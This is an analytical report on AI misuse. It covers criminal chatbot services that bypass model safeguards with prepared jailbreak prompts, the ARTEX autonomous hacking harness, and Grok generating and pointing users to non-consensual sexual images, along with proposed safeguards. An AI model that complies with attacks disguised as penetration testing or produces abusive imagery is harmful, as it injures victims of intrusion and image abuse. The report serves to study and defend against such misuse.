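Criminals have sold ready-made chatbots, which need no installation, since 2023. Many of these services put the same kind of chat window over different models, some open-weight and some closed. ARTEX, a hacking tool released in 2026, lets each user choose the model. Nobody has run a trial that varies the interface and the weights separately, so these tools are the closest thing to a test of whether ease of use matters for both open and closed models. If it does, low-skilled people should be able to misuse these tools with either kind of model. If the choice of model also matters, attackers should prefer some models to others even when the interface is the same.

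### Chatbots sold to criminals

WormGPT, which the security company SlashNext described in July 2023, was the first of these services to become widely known. It was a subscription chatbot, advertised on a hacking forum, that wrote fraudulent business emails and malicious code without refusing. SlashNext reported that it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that was much weaker than ChatGPT. The seller closed it in August 2023 after press coverage, but other sellers kept using the name.

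*Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The researchers coined the title as a name for malicious services built on language models. Of the 212 they examined, only 14 were sold through underground markets and forums. The other 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where people can build and share chatbots that run on somebody else's model.

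Eight models were identified behind the 212 services. OpenAI's models appeared most often, and some services used Anthropic's Claude. Two of the eight, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored and Pygmalion-13B, were open-weight models without the usual refusals. Services that used closed models relied on prepared instructions to get past the safeguards. The seller prepared these instructions once, and every customer could benefit from them without understanding how they worked.

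Prices and quality varied widely. DarkGPT cost 78 cents for 50 messages, EscapeGPT about $65 a month, and WolfGPT a one-time fee of $150. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT produced correct code roughly two-thirds of the time, while WolfGPT was better at writing phishing emails that got past spam filters. All the models in the study are now badly out of date, so these results are weak evidence of what a similar service could do today.

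Later services followed the same pattern. In June 2025 the network security company Cato Networks described two chatbots on the messaging app Telegram that used the WormGPT name. One ran on xAI's hosted Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In November 2025 researchers at Palo Alto Networks found a service called WormGPT 4 on sale for $50 a month, or $220 for permanent access. In February 2026 Google's threat researchers reported that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom-built AI, actually ran on existing commercial and open-source products.

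At DeepSeek's early-2025 price, $50 would have bought about 45 million output tokens, far more than one person could read in a month, so the customers were paying for something other than computing. They presumably wanted a simple page without refusals, and perhaps a seller who didn't ask for their name. Criminals therefore seem to value an easy interface, although we can't tell from the price how much they valued the convenience and how much the lack of refusals. Some customers may also have believed they were getting a special model.

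This market is reasonably good evidence that closed weights alone don't stop criminals from using a model through a chat interface. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a chat service gives its user text or code that he still has to do something with.

### From a stated goal to an action

ARTEX, a penetration-testing harness with no model of its own, automates much more of the work. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models ARTEX can use. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands.

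In general, the harness sends the model the goal and what the agents have learned about the target. The model proposes a step, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to try next. Several agents can work at once, on different routes into one organisation or on different organisations. The cycle can run from first surveying a target to stealing its data. When a request fails, these agents quickly change it and try again, and they immediately use any passwords they find.

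In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian described ARTEX as an agent like Claude but with specific cybersecurity skills.

Those skills make it harder to use ARTEX to test the effect of usability. The user of a general coding agent has to work out which tasks to give it, but ARTEX comes with a routine for breaking into systems. It therefore reduces the need for both task knowledge and computer literacy, and a rise in misuse after its release wouldn't show which of these people had lacked.

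Valadon told ABC News, "Even my grandmother can use it." Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, another security company, joked that this was true as long as she spoke Mandarin, because the original interface was in Chinese. According to Microsoft, other developers have since published versions in other languages. Translating the interface doesn't change what the agents can do, but it lets people who can't read Chinese use them.

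The grandmother would still need someone to install ARTEX, connect it to a model and find a way to pay for using the model. A criminal who hosted ARTEX for paying customers could do all this for her, much as chatbot sellers did for their customers.

### Release, misuse and removal

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, but Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates it to August. The FBI also estimates the tool's popularity "within 10 weeks" of release. If those ten weeks ended when the developer withdrew it, the release was around 30 July, so the two dates may be only days apart.

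Criminals were using it by August. The FBI describes financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Other victims were in government, defence, energy, healthcare and several other sectors.

On 8 October the developer announced that people had misused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and ended public updates. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, quotes him as saying he had meant it for learning, research and authorised testing. He also said the project would become closed source. By then other people had copied and adapted the code. The FBI says that these adapted versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO remained available.

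So the harness has its own degree of openness, separate from the model's. Its developer cannot recall distributed copies, just as Meta cannot recall Llama, so any remaining control lies with whoever hosts the model.

#### The ConnectWise attack

The best-known ARTEX campaign was run by a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft says the group had been breaching organisations in government, aerospace, finance and other sectors since September. Most of its attempts failed, but in several cases it went from choosing a target to holding administrator-level access in less than three hours.

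In October the group attacked customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. It used stolen credentials from a ConnectWise backup service to get at Microsoft 365 accounts. The attack involved 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute.

Accounts of the outcome differ. The FBI's November alert originally described a compromise that "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", a tenant being one organisation's separate area within a cloud service. The text published six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers instead to "attempted sign-ins" to those tenants, so the FBI seems to have corrected the alert. The confusion may have started with Microsoft. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying the group used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250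 tenants, which could mean either access or attempted sign-ins.

It is safer to treat 2,250 as the number of organisations the attackers tried to get into. Microsoft also counted more than 111,000 failed log-ons on 11 October alone, but these may belong to a separate password-guessing effort, so they don't show how many of the 2,250 the group got into. An assessor who counted all 2,250 as victims could exaggerate the harm many times over.

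#### The official warnings

The FBI's November alert dealt mainly with ARTEX. On 1 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, issued a wider warning. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) also names Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

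In its second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, the FBI calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks and dates such campaigns to at least October. The notice names no victims. Constantin (2026) explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that US agencies now use "super intelligence" as a label for AI in general, so the notice's title is less alarming than it sounds.

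Some rumours about ARTEX went beyond the evidence. The November alert came out during a run of failures at Microsoft 365, US air traffic control and several banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting the tool to any of these failures.

### Why a console is not an attacker

Users control ARTEX through a web console that is sometimes visible from the open internet. Researchers have counted these consoles much as they counted exposed Ollama servers.

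| Period | What researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2026 | Hosts with an exposed ARTEX installation | 1,465 |
| Early November 2026 | Exposed consoles, as the FBI reported them | Over 1,600 |
| 1 June to 24 November 2026 | All exposed consoles seen at any time | 8,427 |
| Part of the 8,427 | Consoles first seen after the removal from GitHub | 7,596 |

The first count comes from *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), written for Censys, and Greig traces the FBI's figure to Censys as well. The cumulative total comes from The Hacker News, as reported in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The early figures describe roughly one moment, while 8,427 is a total for nearly six months, so the difference doesn't mean that the number of consoles grew fivefold in November. Like the year-long total of Ollama servers, the cumulative total overstates the number online at any one time.

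These figures count consoles, and the number of attackers could be higher or lower. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) points out that security teams use tools like ARTEX to test their own defences. Researchers also install them to see how they work. An attacker may run several consoles or share one with others. The counts also miss consoles behind a firewall or on a private network, where a careful attacker would put them.

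About 90% of the consoles in the longer count first appeared after 8 October, which is strong evidence that the tool stayed easy to get. The increase is a poor measure of growth in criminal use, though, because ARTEX also became famous in October, which gave thousands of security professionals a reason to install it.

It is also hard to tell from attack counts how much ARTEX itself is used. Investigators often recognise an automated attack by its speed and bursts of traffic, which ARTEX shares with similar tools, and ABC News observes that people now use the name ARTEX for the whole class. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, report "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over about three weeks in November. They work for Wiz, a cloud security company that handles such cases, so they are well placed to notice a rise. But defenders had also just learned what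 to look for, and some of the increase may come from recognising attacks they would previously have mistaken for ordinary scripts.

### Which model attackers connect

ARTEX users can choose between leading closed models and cheaper open ones without learning a new interface. The FBI reports that on consoles controlled by attackers, Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. One would expect a fairly even mixture if the model made no difference to users. The FBI attributes these models' popularity to their balance of abilities, their fairly low cost and a lack of observable safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

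This is the best available evidence on which models attackers choose when the interface stays the same. The interface made a certain kind of attack easier whichever model was behind it, but its users still tended to prefer open-weight models. That suggests that safeguards and whether a model's weights are open matter too.

But "Chinese" and "open-weight" are different categories. The FBI groups DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi with Grok, an American model, under "open-source or Chinese-origin models". It also doesn't report how many attackers ran the weights on their own machines. Many probably used a hosted service, as BabidiGhost did with a Flash model until the provider revoked his key. If so, a permissive host attracted them more than the freedom to download the weights did.

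The three reasons are also hard to separate. Agents use many more tokens than chatbots, so price matters to someone who attacks hundreds of targets, and open weights help keep the price down. Openness also does not determine how often a model refuses, since a closed model could be just as permissive and a company that hosts open weights could block attacks.

Stronger models were available, so ability can't fully explain the attackers' choice. They apparently accepted a weaker model that was cheap and complied with their requests. Flash may have been good enough, as it was for BabidiGhost and for the professional testers in the coding-agent trial.

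Attackers may also have connected DeepSeek to ARTEX because it is available and well known in mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models. ARTEX began as a Chinese-language tool, and many of the groups that investigators have linked to it are Chinese. A Chinese penetration tester working with written permission might well connect DeepSeek too. The FBI gives no figures on which models lawful users connect, so nobody can tell whether attackers choose differently.

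Better data could separate these explanations, because each one predicts something different.

| Possible reason for choosing DeepSeek Flash | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Few refusals | Attackers leave when a host starts blocking attacks, even if the price stays the same |
| Low cost | Attackers who don't pay for their own use move to more expensive models |
| Language and local supply | Users of English-language versions choose it less often |

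Evidence for the second row may already exist. Greig describes an Amazon study of Chinese-linked groups that used ARTEX to steal keys for AI models, then used those keys to pay for the search for more. Price matters little to these groups because the keys' owners are billed. If the groups still preferred DeepSeek when they held keys for Claude or GPT, refusals would look like a more important reason than price.

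The sample also overrepresents careless attackers, as recovered logs do, and underrepresents models from companies that close attackers' accounts. If a hundred people try a closed model through ARTEX and most lose access within a day, a later survey will find them using something else. Account controls would have caused the switch, but it would look as if the attackers had never wanted the closed model.

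#### One operator who tried several models

Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking operator who made this choice. He had set up Hermes, the agent that BabidiGhost also used, with DeepSeek. He had also set up Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and configured four more Chinese models. Investigators could see this because his agent accidentally published his home directory.

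DeepSeek became the attacker's main model for automated attacks. Unit 42 concludes that the safeguards on Western models probably made them less useful to him and that he settled on the most permissive option. OpenAI partly confirmed this, saying that its models had refused requests that broke its policies and that it had already disabled an account it believes was his when Unit 42 contacted it.

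There is much less evidence about Claude. The recovered Claude Code history contains ten entries, all connection tests or similar routine tasks, so there is no sign that he asked Claude for help with an attack and was refused. It is also hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the interface, because DeepSeek ran in Hermes while the Western models ran in their own coding agents. He may have preferred Hermes itself, which he could direct from his phone.

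DeepSeek's automated attacks also failed. In the one session that investigators recovered, the agent looked for a promising flaw, gave up on the first product it tried and moved to another with far more installations. It checked about 40 of the 25,209 Chinese systems it could have examined and found three running vulnerable versions. It couldn't break into any of them because their configurations blocked the attack.

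The same man had more success in campaigns that Unit 42 classes as manual, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Codex may have helped with these, because he had given it access to the folders where he developed his attack programs, and Unit 42 noticed that the folders matched his successful campaigns. However, no Codex conversations survived. It is therefore possible that he used the permissive model for the attacks that failed and had help from a closed model with those that worked.

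### Experts use easy tools too

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. This is plausible and fits what low-skilled attackers achieved with Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, but the FBI's alert gives no example of a beginner using the tool. CISA doesn't mention beginners in its bulletin and attributes the change to greater speed and scale.

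The users investigators have named are experienced. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, years before ARTEX existed. CrowdStrike has linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to Vapor Panda, a hacking group that used the same tool. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) links the campaign to a state in its title and reports in its summary that ARTEX accelerated the ConnectWise attack. If ARTEX accelerated the attack, the group could presumably have carried out some version of it without the tool.

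Investigators identify established groups more easily because they can compare new activity with a group's past activity, while a beginner with no record may remain anonymous. The named cases therefore show that experts also choose convenient tools, but not that experts are the main users. An assessor can't treat ease of use as a benefit only to novices, since experts can do more damage than novices with the time they save.

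People still direct the attacks. ThreatRoundup reports that they pick the targets and supervise the agents. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* likewise describes the ConnectWise attack as scripted tooling "steered by an operator". Huntress, which monitors other firms' networks, says its data are consistent with Microsoft's account. Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, so Meyers's claim to ABC News that "now you only need the intent to be successful" goes too far.

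The weaknesses that ARTEX exploits are also old. CISA says that such tools don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target, and Meyers agrees that there is "nothing new under the sun". Established precautions therefore still work.

ARTEX may still add substantial risk by exploiting old flaws. An old flaw is dangerous only when somebody tries to use it, and many badly maintained systems have been safe mainly because no competent attacker had time for them. The FBI says that ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and half-forgotten company applications. Suppose that 10,000 organisations have the same unpatched flaw and skilled attackers can get to 100 of them a year. A tool that lets the same attackers try all 10,000 adds a great deal of risk without any new technique, and so does one that brings in many less skilled attackers. These two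 cases call for different responses, but counting incidents won't show which one is happening.

McCarthy and Ramati obtained one ARTEX operator's leaked logs and could follow an attack from both sides. Investigators with access to more such consoles could record which model each one used, where it ran, and the operator's success rate and apparent skill. Data from a few hundred consoles could show whether beginners succeed with ARTEX at all, and whether a closed model holds them back more than an open one.

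## Assessing image apps that need no technical skill

If ease of use affects any kind of misuse, it should affect the use of apps to make sexual images of real people. Someone who makes such an image of a classmate has done harm as soon as the image exists, whereas a person who attacks a company with ARTEX still has to find a way in and then do something with whatever they steal. Sharing the image makes the harm much worse, but most teenagers already know how to post a picture. People have made these images in large numbers both with apps built on open-weight models and with a closed-weight model inside a social network.

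These fake images cause serious harm. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, a category that includes both real and artificial images. The victims described immediate distress, isolation and ruptured social lives.

### From face-swapping code to a single photo

Around 2018, making sexual deepfakes meant running code that put the target's face into an existing pornographic video. Users had to get the software working. They also needed plenty of footage of the target, so most victims were famous women. An app that undressed people in still photos appeared in about 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

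Open-weight image models spread from 2022, and hobbyists published small add-on files that let a model generate images of a particular person. SWGfL's *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains* cites an Oxford Internet Institute study that found 35,000 of these adapted models, with nearly 15 million downloads. Using them still took some computer literacy, because the user had to install the software and choose compatible files.

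Commercial services then took over the work of running image models. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a study for the research company Graphika, found 34 providers of "undressing" images whose websites together had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Lakatos thought these services had grown mainly because open image models had become more capable and easier to get. Customers could use a simple page instead of hosting and running a model themselves, which he noted takes time and sometimes a lot of money.

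By 2023, a user needed only an internet connection and one photo to make a fake nude. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that in 2023 girls in at least nine countries discovered that male classmates had turned their photos into nudes. So many separate cases in one year suggest that the boys didn't need technical skill, though some may have had it.

### Visitors, money and schools

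In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) call the barrier to making this material "remarkably low". They cite an academic audit of 20 websites that sold nudification (using AI to undress people in photos) as a ready-made service.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) provides the broadest recent count. In March 2026 its researchers found 181 websites where a visitor could upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video. The sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Most gave new users a few free images, and some then charged as little as $1 per image. Of the 163 sites that opened from the UK, only two verified that visitors were adults, 61 just had them click a button, and 100 had no age check. The researchers also found at least 36 bots that offered the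 same service inside a messaging app.

The later study's figure of 40 million covers five times as many sites as the 2023 figure of 24 million, including face-swap tools and general image editors without adequate safeguards, so the difference does not show that the market grew by two-thirds. Someone who visits three sites probably counts three times in either total.

Traffic estimates depend heavily on which sites are counted. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudification sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months. The ten busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Some visitors to the sites on that list were presumably editing pictures for harmless reasons, so Indicator's narrower count is the better guide to the nudification trade, which was still growing slowly in the year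 that one of the largest deepfake forums closed.

Estimates of revenue vary even more. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos, Indicator, July 2025) estimates that the trade makes up to $36 million a year. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) lists 135 phone apps with total revenue of $3.9 billion and 5.5 billion downloads. Those totals are a poor measure of the trade's size because they cover all uses of the apps, many of which are ordinary photo or video editors that can also undress people. The project's more useful finding is that test accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy could each download dozens of the apps, with or without parental controls.

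Surveys of young people measure how many have been targeted rather than how many use the apps, and there may be far fewer users than victims because one boy can target every girl in his class. The Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites a survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude. In a Spanish survey by Save the Children, which beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* quotes from Indicator, one in five young people said this had happened to them as minors. The Spanish respondents were describing their whole childhood, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

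### A closed model inside a social network

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it on X, the social network xAI owns, by mentioning its account in a reply. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok.

Fontana and colleagues divide the older way of making these images into four steps: getting a tool, finding and uploading a photo of the target, generating the image in private, and posting it. On X these became a single step. The photo was often already there, a user made the request in a reply beneath it, and Grok answered with a public post that the person in the photo could see.

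Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December. That day, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting on 31 December, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. The editing feature seems to have been available for at least part of the earlier period, so ease of use can't explain the surge by itself. Musk showed a huge audience what the tool could do, and it was so easy to use that they could copy him immediately.

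The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. Its reporters ran AI models over 525,000 images and checked a selection by eye. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk once sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

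The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) presents 23,000 as a minimum count of child sexual abuse images, but the estimate is too uncertain to support that. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group didn't examine users' requests, so its total may include invented people. The group also counted people in swimwear. Even so, the lowest of these estimates would still mean abuse on an enormous scale.

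Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with one of the largest deepfake forums, which held 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison exaggerates Grok's lead, because most people who use nudification apps make images in private and leave nothing for researchers to count. If one in ten visits to the ten busiest sites produced an image, those sites would make more than five million images a month, though nobody outside the companies knows the real rate. Grok certainly made this abuse more public and probably made it more common, but we can't tell how many of its users would otherwise have used an app.

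### What X changed, and what happened next

X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to edit real people into revealing clothing. Neither change applied to Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private when Conger and colleagues published their analysis on 22 January.

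They report that the first change significantly reduced the number of images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for requests to alter a woman's appearance and found 428,000 posts between November and 1 April. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January, so requests were already falling before the second change. Having to pay and leave a payment record may have deterred many people, but public attention was also moving on, and some users may have feared the consequences.

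There were about 33,000 such requests in February and 15,000 in March. These figures are more reliable for the trend than for the total, because the search found far fewer requests in five months than the number of sexualised images Grok made in nine days.

Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still complying with requests for intimate imagery, although the Institute for Strategic Dialogue thought it had stopped. They collected two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and analysed the 50,041 that included a Grok-made image they could still retrieve. An AI model screened these conversations, and a person checked every case it flagged. They confirmed that in 1,526 of the conversations analysed, about 3%, a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery and Grok supplied it. In 57 of these, the users said they were the person in the picture, so some may have consented.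 One person made the final judgements, to spare others from seeing the material, and another reviewer might have classified some cases differently. Still, this is stronger evidence than an impression from a search, because the reviewer saw both the requests and what Grok produced.

The 65% and 3% figures do not show a fall in the share of abusive images, because the first covers all sexualised images and the second covers only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about the trend. But requests and the total number of images both fell sharply, so there was probably much less of this abuse on X by March than in early January.

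A small group was responsible for much of what remained. The confirmed cases involved 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. If the paid-only rule worked as X described it, all of these users were paying customers, and X could have closed their accounts.

### Apps and a built-in feature compared

| | Nudification apps, typically built on open models | Grok's image editing on X |
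|---|---|---|
| Steps for the user | Find a service, upload a photo, perhaps pay, post the result elsewhere | Reply to a photo |
| Reach | Tens of millions of visits a month, mostly for private use | Over 4.4 million public images of all kinds in nine days |
| Who can see the misuse | The app's operator, who profits from it | X, and anyone who reads the thread |
| Speed of correction | Individual sites close, but the trade continues | First limit after nine days, second after two weeks; some abuse continued in March |

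Grok and the apps require nearly the same skill, but Grok saved its users effort and gave them an audience that included the person they were humiliating. An assessor who asked only whether a novice could use the feature would have rated it about the same as the apps and missed these two differences, which made it worse.

X could change the feature for all its users at once, which the developer of a downloadable model can't do. But X could see the requests from the first day and acted only after a global outcry. The app operators can also see what their customers upload, and their business is digitally undressing people. Monitoring therefore reduces misuse only if the company doing it has a reason to act.

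Outsiders had much less information. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under an EU law that gives researchers a way to study such risks, and X refused. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

X changed the feature faster than it removed the images. Some images that Grok had made the previous December were still on the site in late March. Regulators took even longer. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, and the EU's ban on nudification apps did not begin to apply until December.

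Switching off a single feature cannot stop these apps. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked closely at 28 of the 181 sites it studied, it identified at least 12 groups of domains that seemed to share an operator, so an operator who loses one site may have others running. Chatbots can also make the apps easier to find, even if they refuse to make the images themselves. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, found that when X users asked Grok which app was best for undressing people, Grok named services and linked to them.

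### Crimes with more steps

An easier tool won't increase every crime this much. Suppose that 10,000 people want to do something harmful, but only 500 can operate the software it requires. A simple app raises that number to 9,500. If the output is itself the harm, all of them succeed, which is a 19-fold increase. If the crime has three further steps, and everyone has a one-in-five chance of completing each, the number who succeed rises from 4 to 76. This is also a 19-fold increase, but only because the newcomers are as good at the later steps as the original 500. If the newcomers have only a one-in-20 chance at each step, the number rises from 4 to about 5.

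Extortion with a fake nude, which Lakatos warned about in 2023, is one such crime. An image app can make the picture, but the extortionist still has to contact the victim, make a believable threat and collect the money without getting caught.

Anyone can also see at a glance whether a fake photo looks real, whereas people in the medical trial had trouble judging a chatbot's suggestions. Users of an image app can try again until they like the result, so they need almost no knowledge of the task.

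Crimes committed entirely on a computer fall between image abuse and biological weapons, because a coding agent can take over later steps as well as the first, though BabidiGhost still had to direct his agent constantly. As agents need less direction, evidence from image abuse should become a better guide to intrusions. It will remain a poor guide to biological weapons while someone still has to do the laboratory work by hand.

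## Choosing safeguards in the interface and around it

A company that runs its own image app or coding agent can check users before they start, interrupt them while they work and ban them afterwards. A developer that publishes weights loses most of these options once someone downloads the files. App stores, hosting platforms, search engines and governments then have to act instead, usually by restricting the interface that makes the weights easy to use.

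The table compares the main safeguards for a hosted tool. Few of their effects have been measured, so most entries are judgements based on how each one works.

| Safeguard | Most likely to stop | Least likely to stop | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bans | Repeat offenders | First-time offenders | The same behaviour returns under new accounts |
| Age limits | Schoolchildren | Adults | Test accounts registered to children get in |
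| Identity checks | Novices, and people who won't put their name to a crime | Organised groups and dishonest insiders | Investigators trace misuse to approved accounts |
| Warnings | People who hadn't realised they were doing harm | Committed criminals | People who see a warning carry on as often as those who don't |
| Confirmation before an agent acts | Careless users | Anyone who wants the harmful result | Users approve almost everything within seconds |
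| Rate limits | Spammers and others who need volume | Someone who needs a single image | Honest heavy users hit the limit more often than abusers |
| Monitoring | Novices who state their aims openly | Skilled users whose requests look like ordinary work | Victims report abuse that the company missed |

### Checks before a person gets in

Account bans can prevent a good deal of misuse when the same people misuse a model repeatedly. If X had banned each of the 839 Grok users in the study by Fontana and colleagues after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented at most 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. This upper limit assumes that X would have spotted every case immediately and that no banned user would have opened a new account.

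Age limits matter most where many of the offenders are children, as with fake nudes of classmates. A company can check someone's age without learning who they are, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, favours this approach. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise online platforms to avoid age checks that clearly identify users. They also say that the EU's child-safety rules alone don't justify storing a user's age permanently. An age check that follows this advice protects privacy and can keep out a 14-year-old, but it may not help the company recognise an adult it has already banned.

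OpenAI vets users before giving them its strongest help with computer security. A professional checking whether a flaw is real may type the same request as an attacker, and a filter that reads only the request can't tell them apart. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* describes the programme for vetted users, also known as Daybreak Access, which has tiers named Blue and Red. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* lists malware analysis and patch testing among the permitted uses, and reports that OpenAI is tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

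Individual applicants must show government identification and pass know-your-customer checks like a bank's, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential that stays on a physical device. Members without one have only standard access to ChatGPT. The passkey makes it harder to steal an approved member's account. Some attackers in the 2026 intrusions used stolen coding agents or API keys, so accounts with extra access would be an obvious target.

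These checks are harder for novices to pass than for experts, because a novice has no professional work to describe. An organised group may be able to present a convincing employee. North Korean workers, for example, got technology jobs under false pretences. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page for businesses, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". To judge how much misuse they prevent, outsiders would need to know how many applicants OpenAI rejects and how often it finds misuse by those it approves.

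The value of an identity check also depends on whether it covers individual users. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan noted that OpenAI's identity check for API customers verified organisations, not individual users. If a verified company runs a chat page for a hundred customers, OpenAI knows who owns the page but may know nothing about a customer who is planning a fraud.

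A similar scheme could work for biology, where many legitimate users belong to a university or company that can vouch for them. Beginners could keep using the ordinary product for almost everything else.

### Interventions during use

Warnings are easy to add, but they seem to have been rare in early products. Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2024) drew on more than a hundred articles for *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* and found "little to no warning" that a request could lead to misuse. They gave the example of someone who asks for a chatbot that replies to social media posts with misinformation. They think the system should tell the user that this can count as misuse and explain why.

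The finding is a single sentence with no count. Many of the systems were also research prototypes, whose designers had little reason to plan for criminals. The finding is therefore weak evidence about commercial products, even those from 2024.

Some products now show warnings. OpenAI's troubleshooting page has a section on unexpected "cyber safety messages", so at least some OpenAI users see them. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use by issuing warnings, limiting functions or suspending the service, as Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*.

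Luera and colleagues did not test whether warnings change what people do. A large provider could test this on requests that its model already refuses. It would show a random half of the users a plain refusal and the other half a refusal with an explanation of the harm and the legal risk, then count how many people in each group tried again. If 50% tried again after a plain refusal and 40% after a warning, about 385 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would add little risk because the model would refuse everyone the first time.

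X's decision to limit Grok's image generation to paying users is the closest thing to a test of added steps as a safeguard, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the public outcry.

A confirmation step makes an agent ask before it takes a consequential action, such as running a command on another computer. This mainly protects against accidents, since an attacker would simply approve the action. In the penetration-testing trial, for example, a prompt that named the new machines might have kept some of the agents inside the permitted network. But honest users will also approve automatically if they have to answer the same question 200 times a day, so confirmation works better when the harness asks rarely and shows exactly what will change.

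Developers can also require a person to carry out some actions. Klyman found that AI21 Labs did not allow users to automatically post its models' output on a public site where more than 100 people might see it. Four other developers also prohibited automated posting. An interface could enforce such a rule by making a person press a button for each post.

For hacking tools, proof of permission would be a stronger test than asking users to confirm they have it. Before a hosted security agent tests a website, it could ask the user to place a particular file on the server, which a stranger normally can't do. Professional testers would have to ask their clients to place the file, but they need their clients' permission anyway.

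Rate limits work better when they count something that attackers do much more than honest users. A spending limit would hardly have affected BabidiGhost, whose recorded bill was only about $27. A limit on the number of strangers' systems an agent contacts might have, because he targeted an average of almost 500 installations a day and few honest users need to contact that many. The model's host can often see these contacts because the harness sends it the results of commands.

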